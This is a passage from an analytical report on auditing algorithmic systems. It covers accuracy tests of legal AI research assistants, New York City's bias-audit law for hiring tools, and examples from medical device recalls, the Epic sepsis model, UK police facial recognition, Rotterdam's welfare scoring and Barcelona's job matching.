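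Some products also limit the length of a question. Westlaw's survey tool accepted only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the explanation that accompanied each question, which may have caused some of the tool's errors. The test is fair to the product, since customers face the same limit, but it may understate the underlying model's accuracy. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on the search mode, so a single accuracy figure would hide this variation. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

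Companies can change a product without telling the tester. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the answers, especially those of Lexis+ AI, changed during their study, and could not tell whether LexisNexis had altered its own software or the supplier had updated the language model. A larger change may be under way at Thomson Reuters, which now advertises its own language model for legal work (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The law changes too, so an unchanged product can suddenly start giving wrong answers. A test result therefore needs a date and a version number, but customers often have no version number to record.

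The most realistic test material is a lawyer's own case files, which clients expect to remain confidential. An auditor who uses only public rulings and invented facts won't test how the system handles records such as a 500-page scan with handwritten notes. Williams proposes test kits that a law firm or legal aid office could run on its own files and computers. The office could then share error rates without sharing documents. Small offices would need help, because someone must still decide the correct answers.

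Vals AI estimated that one person would have needed more than 400 hours to score the answers in its February 2025 test, so it used a language model instead. Magesh and colleagues refused to do this because language models often confuse what a court decided with something it only mentioned, and a grader with that weakness would approve answers that make the same mistake. A sensible compromise is to have software check whether cited cases exist and quotations are exact, and to have lawyers grade a random sample of answers for everything else.

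Answers compiled by lawyers can be wrong. Afane and colleagues examined 181 cases in which STARA had apparently reported a provision that did not exist. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed the provision. Correcting these errors raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the 92% should not be compared with Westlaw's 58%. In a sample of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw's tool, five were correct. If the same share held for all 596 of its apparent false alarms, its accuracy would rise by about four percentage points at most.

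Other answers can reasonably be disputed. Michigan's code, for example, still contains a benefits formula that applied only before October 2000, and it is unclear whether a survey of state laws should count it. In a new area of law, two good lawyers may disagree until a court decides. A tester can mark such questions as disputed in advance and check whether the assistant mentions the disagreement, which is often what a lawyer most needs to know.

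Finally, a language model's good score does not show that the product built on it is accurate. In October 2026, the best model on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, scored 88.56%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. But most of those tasks supply the text the model has to analyse, while a legal research product has to find it first. If the search finds the right documents 75% of the time and the model then answers correctly 88% of the time, the product gives a properly supported answer 66% of the time. Poor searches contributed to almost half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations in the Stanford test.

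*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) extends the point to what happens after the product answers. A benchmark measures the model's answers, a product test measures drafts, and a study of a law firm might measure the work after a lawyer has reviewed it. Each study can be sound without supporting the next, because they measure different things on different cases. To know whether an assistant is safe for its clerks, a court has to test the assistant with clerks, on the court's own type of case.

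### How to test an assistant for bias

None of these tests compared how legal assistants treat different groups. An auditor could do this with matched questions, as in CV audits. For example, two descriptions of an eviction could differ only in the tenant's name or dialect. Lawyers who do not know which version produced each answer would then record whether it lists every available defence, whether it recommends fighting or settling, what sum it suggests, and whether its citations are sound.

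The auditor may change only details that are legally irrelevant. A tenant's name should not affect an eviction case, but nationality can decide a deportation case, so an assistant that ignored it would be wrong.

Names could affect which documents a legal AI assistant retrieves, as well as what it writes. Magesh and colleagues think Lexis+ AI may have chosen a case in response to a question about the fictional Judge Luther Wilgarten because the plaintiff's surname was Luther. If a client's name can bring up cases about people with similar names, two clients with the same problem could get advice based on different law. An auditor should therefore compare both the documents the assistant retrieved and its answers.

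Matched questions would not reveal that an assistant is good at company law but bad at welfare law, because it would treat every name alike while still serving poor people worse. Williams cites earlier research on general language models which found that the risk of error is greatest in lower courts and less prominent jurisdictions. An auditor could test for this by comparing error rates between areas of law. Detecting a difference between error rates of 17% and 27% four times in five would take about 265 questions in each area, more than the entire Stanford test used. The need for so many questions is a strong argument for allowing automated queries.

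### The vendors' side

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both disputed the Stanford results. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate, and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks. LexisNexis has since narrowed its claim, saying it promises real linked citations, not perfection. Vendors also complain that results are out of date by the time they appear. Artificial Lawyer considers this fair, since Vals AI published its research test three months after collecting the answers. That test also allowed no follow-up questions, although lawyers using the product can refine a question.

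These objections have some force, but they support more testing. If results are out of date in three months, testers need permanent access to repeat the test every quarter. If the company's own tests show a lower rate, it can publish the questions and the grades. Thomson Reuters' own *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* recommends that law firms use independent, task-based comparisons, and cites the Vals AI test in which CoCounsel did well.

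Lawyers have to check the output whether or not the tool has been audited, but Magesh and colleagues argue that a lawyer who verifies every statement loses much of the time the product was supposed to save, and one who verifies only some has no data for deciding which ones. New York's courts adopted a model rule in 2026 under which people who use AI for court filings must understand its "capabilities and limitations". Williams notes that the rule applies even to people without a lawyer, and that under official guidance, legal aid programmes should measure their own error rates. The duty to test thus falls on those with the least money and access, while the companies that hold the data have no comparable duty.

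### Ways to open the products to testing

The simplest remedy is secure test access. A vendor would give approved testers an account that permits automated queries, shows which version is being tested and keeps the questions out of the product's training data. The vendor would reveal no code, so trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse. Magesh and colleagues observe that legal AI has no trusted body like the US standards institute NIST, which tests facial recognition software from many companies. They also kept half of their questions unpublished so that a later test could include some no company had seen.

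A vendor can also run the tests itself under outside control, as Amsterdam's staff did for reporters. This suits tests that use customers' real questions, which only the vendor has and which contain confidential details. The auditor would specify how to draw a random sample of questions and grade the answers, and would receive only totals. The vendor could cheat by testing a better version of the product than it sells. To detect this, the auditor could send some test questions through an ordinary customer's account and compare the error rates.

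When an auditor needs the code or training data, a duty of confidentiality can protect that material, as the protective order did in Pickett. This duty should not cover the findings, because an auditor who may not publish an error rate can help the vendor improve the product but cannot warn its users.

For AI research assistants, secure access to outputs would let auditors answer most of the urgent questions, and vendors would give up little by allowing it. When a score influences a prison sentence, the defence also needs the formula, the data behind it and an expert who can examine both. Courts are well placed to require such access because they can make it a condition of buying the software or, in a scheme like Utah's legal sandbox, of permission to offer it.

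## What New York's mandatory hiring audits found

Since July 2023, New York City has required an independent audit before some hiring software can be used. It was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, so it provides the main evidence on what companies do under such a requirement. Researchers have counted the published audits, interviewed auditors and checked the results.

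### What Local Law 144 requires

In New York City, an employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had the tool audited for bias within the past year, published information about the audit and notified applicants, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer is responsible for meeting these requirements, not the vendor that built the tool.

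The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules narrow this to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

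Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each also gives every applicant an interview and a written test. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and the interview and test 30% each needs an audit, while one that weights all three equally does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The audit reports impact ratios based on these rates.

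The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap can publish the result and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

The notice must tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but employers need not provide one unless another law requires it, for instance for a disabled applicant (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). DLA Piper nevertheless describes this as a right to opt out. For most people, the only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply. The law's supporters expected applicants to use the published results to decide where not to apply, which would push employers and vendors to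 make their tools fairer.

### Few audits and an unknown number missing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

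The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Researchers may have found no audit because an employer does not use such a tool or has decided that its tool is not covered. The employer may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere obscure, or have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders cannot tell how many of the employers with no visible audit were required to publish one.

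The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one other said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours over more than a year. The researchers collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. The city keeps no central register, and some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to manage applications.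 The law may not cover much of that software, so the gap does not measure how many companies broke it. The missing follow-up reports are more suspicious, because an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups had asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the words, as industry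 groups wanted.

As critics had predicted, employers soon argued that their tools were exempt because the software did not entirely replace human decisions. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI audits hiring tools, said many employers held this view. The rules do not exempt a tool for that reason alone. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 of 500 CVs relies on the ranking alone to reject the other 470, even if a person makes the final choice.

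The auditors also had trouble getting data. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may cite trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women.

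The interviewees also disagreed on who counts as independent. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit. Many auditors worked for clients they already knew, and some also sold those clients advice. Two interviewees noted that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

Still, some audits probably did good that the published figures don't show. One auditor described clients who held back data at first but gave full access once early results suggested a problem. Another said the process had made clients think about responsible AI and write down how their systems worked. Neither example shows that an employer changed a biased tool, but audits like these can alert employers to problems they could then fix.

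### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found only nine below 0.8 among 386. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the 386 ratios came from just 13 different reports, about 30 in each, and the nine low ratios could have been spread across as many as nine of them.

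An audit that compares many small groups will often produce a low ratio by chance, so the 53% also does not mean that half the tools discriminate. If a tool is equally likely to select people from every group, and the largest group's selection rate is 50%, a group of 50 people has about a 6% chance of a selection rate below 40%, which would put its ratio below 0.8. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one falls below 0.8 is about 46%.

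All of the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured White applicants over a non-White group by more than the rule allows. The rest showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if some of the low ratios arose by chance.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records, and in the remaining 9% the source was unclear. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so such an audit can find bias only by chance, however the tool treats real people. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

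For tools that give scores, comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 30 applicants, and they are 22 men and 8 women, women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.36. The law does not require anyone to calculate that ratio.

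Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

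### How missing data change an impact ratio

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some people. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out, but not to calculate how including them could change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated this with a simple bound. Suppose *n* people are known to belong to a group and the tool selected *s* of them. Another *x* applicants did not state their group. If all of them belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

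s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, and another 50 applicants gave no information. The group's selection rate is 50%, which equals the most selected group's rate, so the published impact ratio is 1.

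| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50/100 = 50% | 1.00 |
| All in this group, all rejected | 50/150 = 33% | 0.67 |
| All in this group, all selected | 100/150 = 67% | 1.33 |

The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33. At 1.33, the other group would be selected at only 0.75 times the rate of this one. A tool with a published ratio of 1 could therefore breach the four-fifths rule against either group.

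By this method, the true values of 70% of the published impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assigned them to groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. That is still high for a document meant to show applicants whether a tool is fair.

An employer could easily narrow the range, because it knows which of the unknown applicants its tool selected. If the tool selected 25 of the 50, the lowest possible rate for the group is 50/125, or 40%, if the 25 rejected applicants belong to it and the 25 selected ones do not. The highest is 75/125, or 60%. The impact ratio then lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report selection rates for applicants of unknown sex or race.

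### Pooled results that hide individual jobs

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This enlarges the sample, but opposite biases can cancel out. For example, a tool might screen 100 Black and 100 White applicants for each of two jobs. It selects 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the first job, and 60 Black and 40 White applicants for the second. The lower selection rate divided by the higher is 0.67 for each job, but 1 when the data are pooled.

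Pooling can hide such gaps in real hiring data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor whose software judged applicants by how they played online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group also had a ratio above 0.8.

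The researchers then analysed each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. By this standard, 10.6% of positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received about 40,000 applications from Black people, 26% of all such applications in the data. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

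The applications date from 2018 to 2022, before the city began enforcing the law, and come from several countries, so the study does not measure bias in New York's audited tools. But it shows that the kind of pooled calculation the city allows can miss large gaps. The study found these gaps even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models. Most applicants did not state their race, and the researchers think this probably made them underestimate the problem.

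An employer can rely on an audit that contains little or no data from its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical figures, probably because they came from the same analysis. That may be legal, but applicants who read such a report can't tell whether it describes the employer they are applying to.

### The Comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

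The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in the first two years it relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026). DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about such tools, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

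The low number of complaints (two) is therefore not evidence that employers obeyed the law, especially because applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gave its tool.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Some of these may turn out to be lawful, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

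*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), delivered six months earlier, gives part of the explanation. Mayuga, then head of the department, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its strategy as an "education-first approach".

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*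 reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes make fines more likely, but no fine under Local Law 144 seems to be publicly known so far.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how the tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The study and the office could uncover more violations, but neither would change what an audit has to measure.

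### Three explanations for a poor record

The published audits reveal little because the required test is weak. The rules let auditors pool data, compare scores with the median and leave out some applicants, and each of these can hide a real gap between groups. Stricter enforcement of the current rules would mostly produce more audits with the same faults. Even a perfect measurement would not stop an employer from using a biased tool, because no result counts as a failure.

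**Weak enforcement** let defective reports stay online and gave employers little to fear from skipping an audit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. The department's new staff could fix many of these problems without a change in the law, but they could not demand an audit from an employer that gives its tool just under the weight that triggers the requirement.

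The best explanation for the small number of audits is that the law's design lets firms opt out. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Employers also have a reason to opt out, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue, and losing a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine. New York State has since amended its human rights law to require employers to justify practices with a disparate impact, which makes an unfavourable audit riskier to publish.

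This incentive is strongest for employers with the worst results, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed an audit with low ratios in two areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

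The opt-out seems the most damaging of the three, because it also makes the other two harder to fix. Without a list of employers that use these tools, inspectors do not know which employers to check, and researchers cannot tell whether the published audits are typical. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. That would still miss employers that consider themselves exempt, so the city should also require those employers to register and explain why they are exempt, much as the EU AI Act requires of providers that claim an exemption.

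New York's record is good evidence against one kind of mandatory audit, in which companies decide whether they are covered and no result counts as a failure. It is much weaker evidence about audits with a pass mark, full access to data and active inspectors, since the city has tried none of these. It also doesn't show whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody has compared hiring in New York before and after the law applied. Researchers might be able to do this by repeating the experiment mentioned earlier, which sent fictitious applications to 108 large US employers from 2019 to 2021, before the law applied. If the original study included enough New York jobs, they could test the same employers again and check whether the racial gap had narrowed more in New York than in other cities.

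## Evidence from medicine, policing, welfare and advertising

New York's law is only one test of whether audits protect people. Hospitals, police forces, benefits offices and advertising platforms have also used systems that somebody examined, and several of these cases show what happened after the examiner found a fault.

### What it means to catch a harm

An audit prevents harm if four conditions are met: the system has a defect, the audit finds it, someone with power over the system acts, and the people whom the defect would have hurt escape it. An auditor's report that a CV tool marks down women meets only the first two. If the vendor then fixes the tool but employers keep running the old version, applicants are no better off.

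The public record gives a distorted picture of how often audits succeed. Suppose 100 developers test their tools before launch, 30 find serious bias, and 25 fix it. Those 25 have little reason to announce it. Journalists will mainly hear about the other five, so testing will look useless even though it worked in 25 of the 30 cases. Published successes can make audits look more effective than they are, because companies can choose which ones to release. Known cases therefore can't establish a success rate, but they do show where audits tend to fail.

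### Recalls of medical devices

Medicine has the longest record of compulsory review before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly all such devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The procedure does not require a new trial on patients. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI.

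*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with FDA recall records. Sixty devices had 182 recalls between them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without any reported clinical validation, after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period.

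A newer study weakens the evidence that testing medical devices before sale prevents faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. However, they also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software, so part of the difference may come from the type of device.

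Ren and colleagues adjusted for such features. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it had none, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. When it was unclear from public documents whether a device had a study, its risk of recall was 1.39 times as high as with a study, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no effect. They still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was raised. The evidence that clinical studies reduce recalls is suggestive at best.

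Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A recall happens only when somebody finds a fault and acts on it, so a device without one may be safe, or its users may have missed a fault. Many recalls have nothing to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list causes such as low battery life and a lubricating grease that left spots on head scans. A single device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls they counted.

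Recall data are even less useful for detecting bias, since a manufacturer is unlikely to recall a device over a performance gap between groups that nobody measured. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and found no bias assessment in 91%. The proportion with an assessment rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared later.

Published research fills little of this gap. For *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), Walston, Takita and colleagues collected 545 studies that tested radiology products on patients. Only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. Without such figures, readers cannot rule out very poor results for one group. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, 47 of them women, and the software finds it in 84. If all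 16 it missed were women, it found the disease in only 31 of the 47, or 66%. If 14 of the 100 were Asian, it could have missed all of them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

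The best-known outside test is the 2021 paper *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, in which University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model reached 0.63, while the company's own tests had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

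Epic disputed the study. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers conceded the company's analysis wasn't wrong, but said Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and of little use to doctors. How good the model looked again depended on the choice of label. Wong and colleagues say another likely cause is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by using what the doctor already knew.

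In 2022 Epic released a second version that dealt with these problems and that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. They found no major gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from different rates of sepsis. But when the new version was set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged were false alarms. The alarm threshold needed to catch that many cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

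Outsiders found the defect and the vendor produced a better model, but many patients did not benefit from it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original. Wong and colleagues also did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

### Police facial recognition in Britain

British police compare faces from security cameras, phones and social media with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more suspects, but also more innocent people who resemble them.

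The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test the software. NPL (2025) ran it on stored images from the Metropolitan Police. If the person was in the database, the software returned the right photograph in over 99% of searches at the setting police used.

The bias appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. At a lower setting, the software returned a wrong person in 0.04% of such searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. A test that compared only racial groups would not have shown that most of these errors occurred in searches for women.

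Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after police forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead. But many of the lost leads may have pointed to the wrong person, and without knowing how many, the police could not tell how much useful evidence they had lost.

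The Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Yet the results of the NPL test did not become public until December 2025. The data protection regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

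By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents Britain's elected police commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

The Home Office's main defence is that trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it. NPL's test on stored images could not measure how well they do this. In November 2026 police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was a lead rather than evidence, and that some acted on matches without enough further checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the findings. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still biased two years after police chiefs had learned of the problem.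 A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The Home Office handled the replacement better. It had NPL test the new algorithm, from the company Idemia, before any police force used it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that some settings combined high accuracy with no significant differences between groups.

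Any such result holds only for particular settings, so a police force that lowers the match threshold to get more leads can no longer rely on the test. NPL also tested software that compares passers-by with a watchlist, including a system that the Metropolitan Police used. Biometric Update reported that, at lower thresholds, this system produced significantly more false matches for Black people than for Asian or white people. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that another product, Corsight's Apollo 4, showed no significant differences at the two higher of three thresholds.

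### Welfare scores in Rotterdam and France

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The code included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias.

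Rotterdam eventually tested its model in other ways. The city says that similar internal assessments found bias it could not eliminate, and that it changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. If so, Rotterdam caught the harm itself, but only after the model had selected thousands of people.

The reporters later obtained the code, the list of 315 variables and the finished model. The city also gave them training data by accident, in the source code of a file of charts. They made two copies of the data, marked everyone as speaking poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and ran both through the model. People were 2.2 times as likely to score in the high-risk range when marked as speaking poor Dutch. In a similar comparison, a migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to score in that range as a single Dutch man's.

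Although the reporters had more access than outsiders usually get, they did not have the results of the investigations. They could show that the model treated groups differently but could not calculate error rates or check whether any of the differences reflected real rule-breaking.

Detecting some of the model's faults required no fairness measure. Age affected the score more than any other variable, but only 52 people in the training data, about 0.4%, were under 27, compared with nearly 7% of recipients. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks had found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases, so the model would have been right about roughly 32% of the people it picked. Of 1,000 people investigated in a year, about 680 would have done nothing wrong. An ordinary accuracy test before launch, with a minimum passing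 score, might have stopped the model.

### An employment service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined the whole matching process, not just the software, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to a staff member, who turns the requirements into search terms and runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial platform that returns a list of candidates. The staff member then draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

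Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The outcome looks fair in total, but it looks different when the figures are broken down.

| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
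| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Within most sectors, the agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, though people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed their records. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall selection rates, like those New York City requires, would have found nothing wrong.

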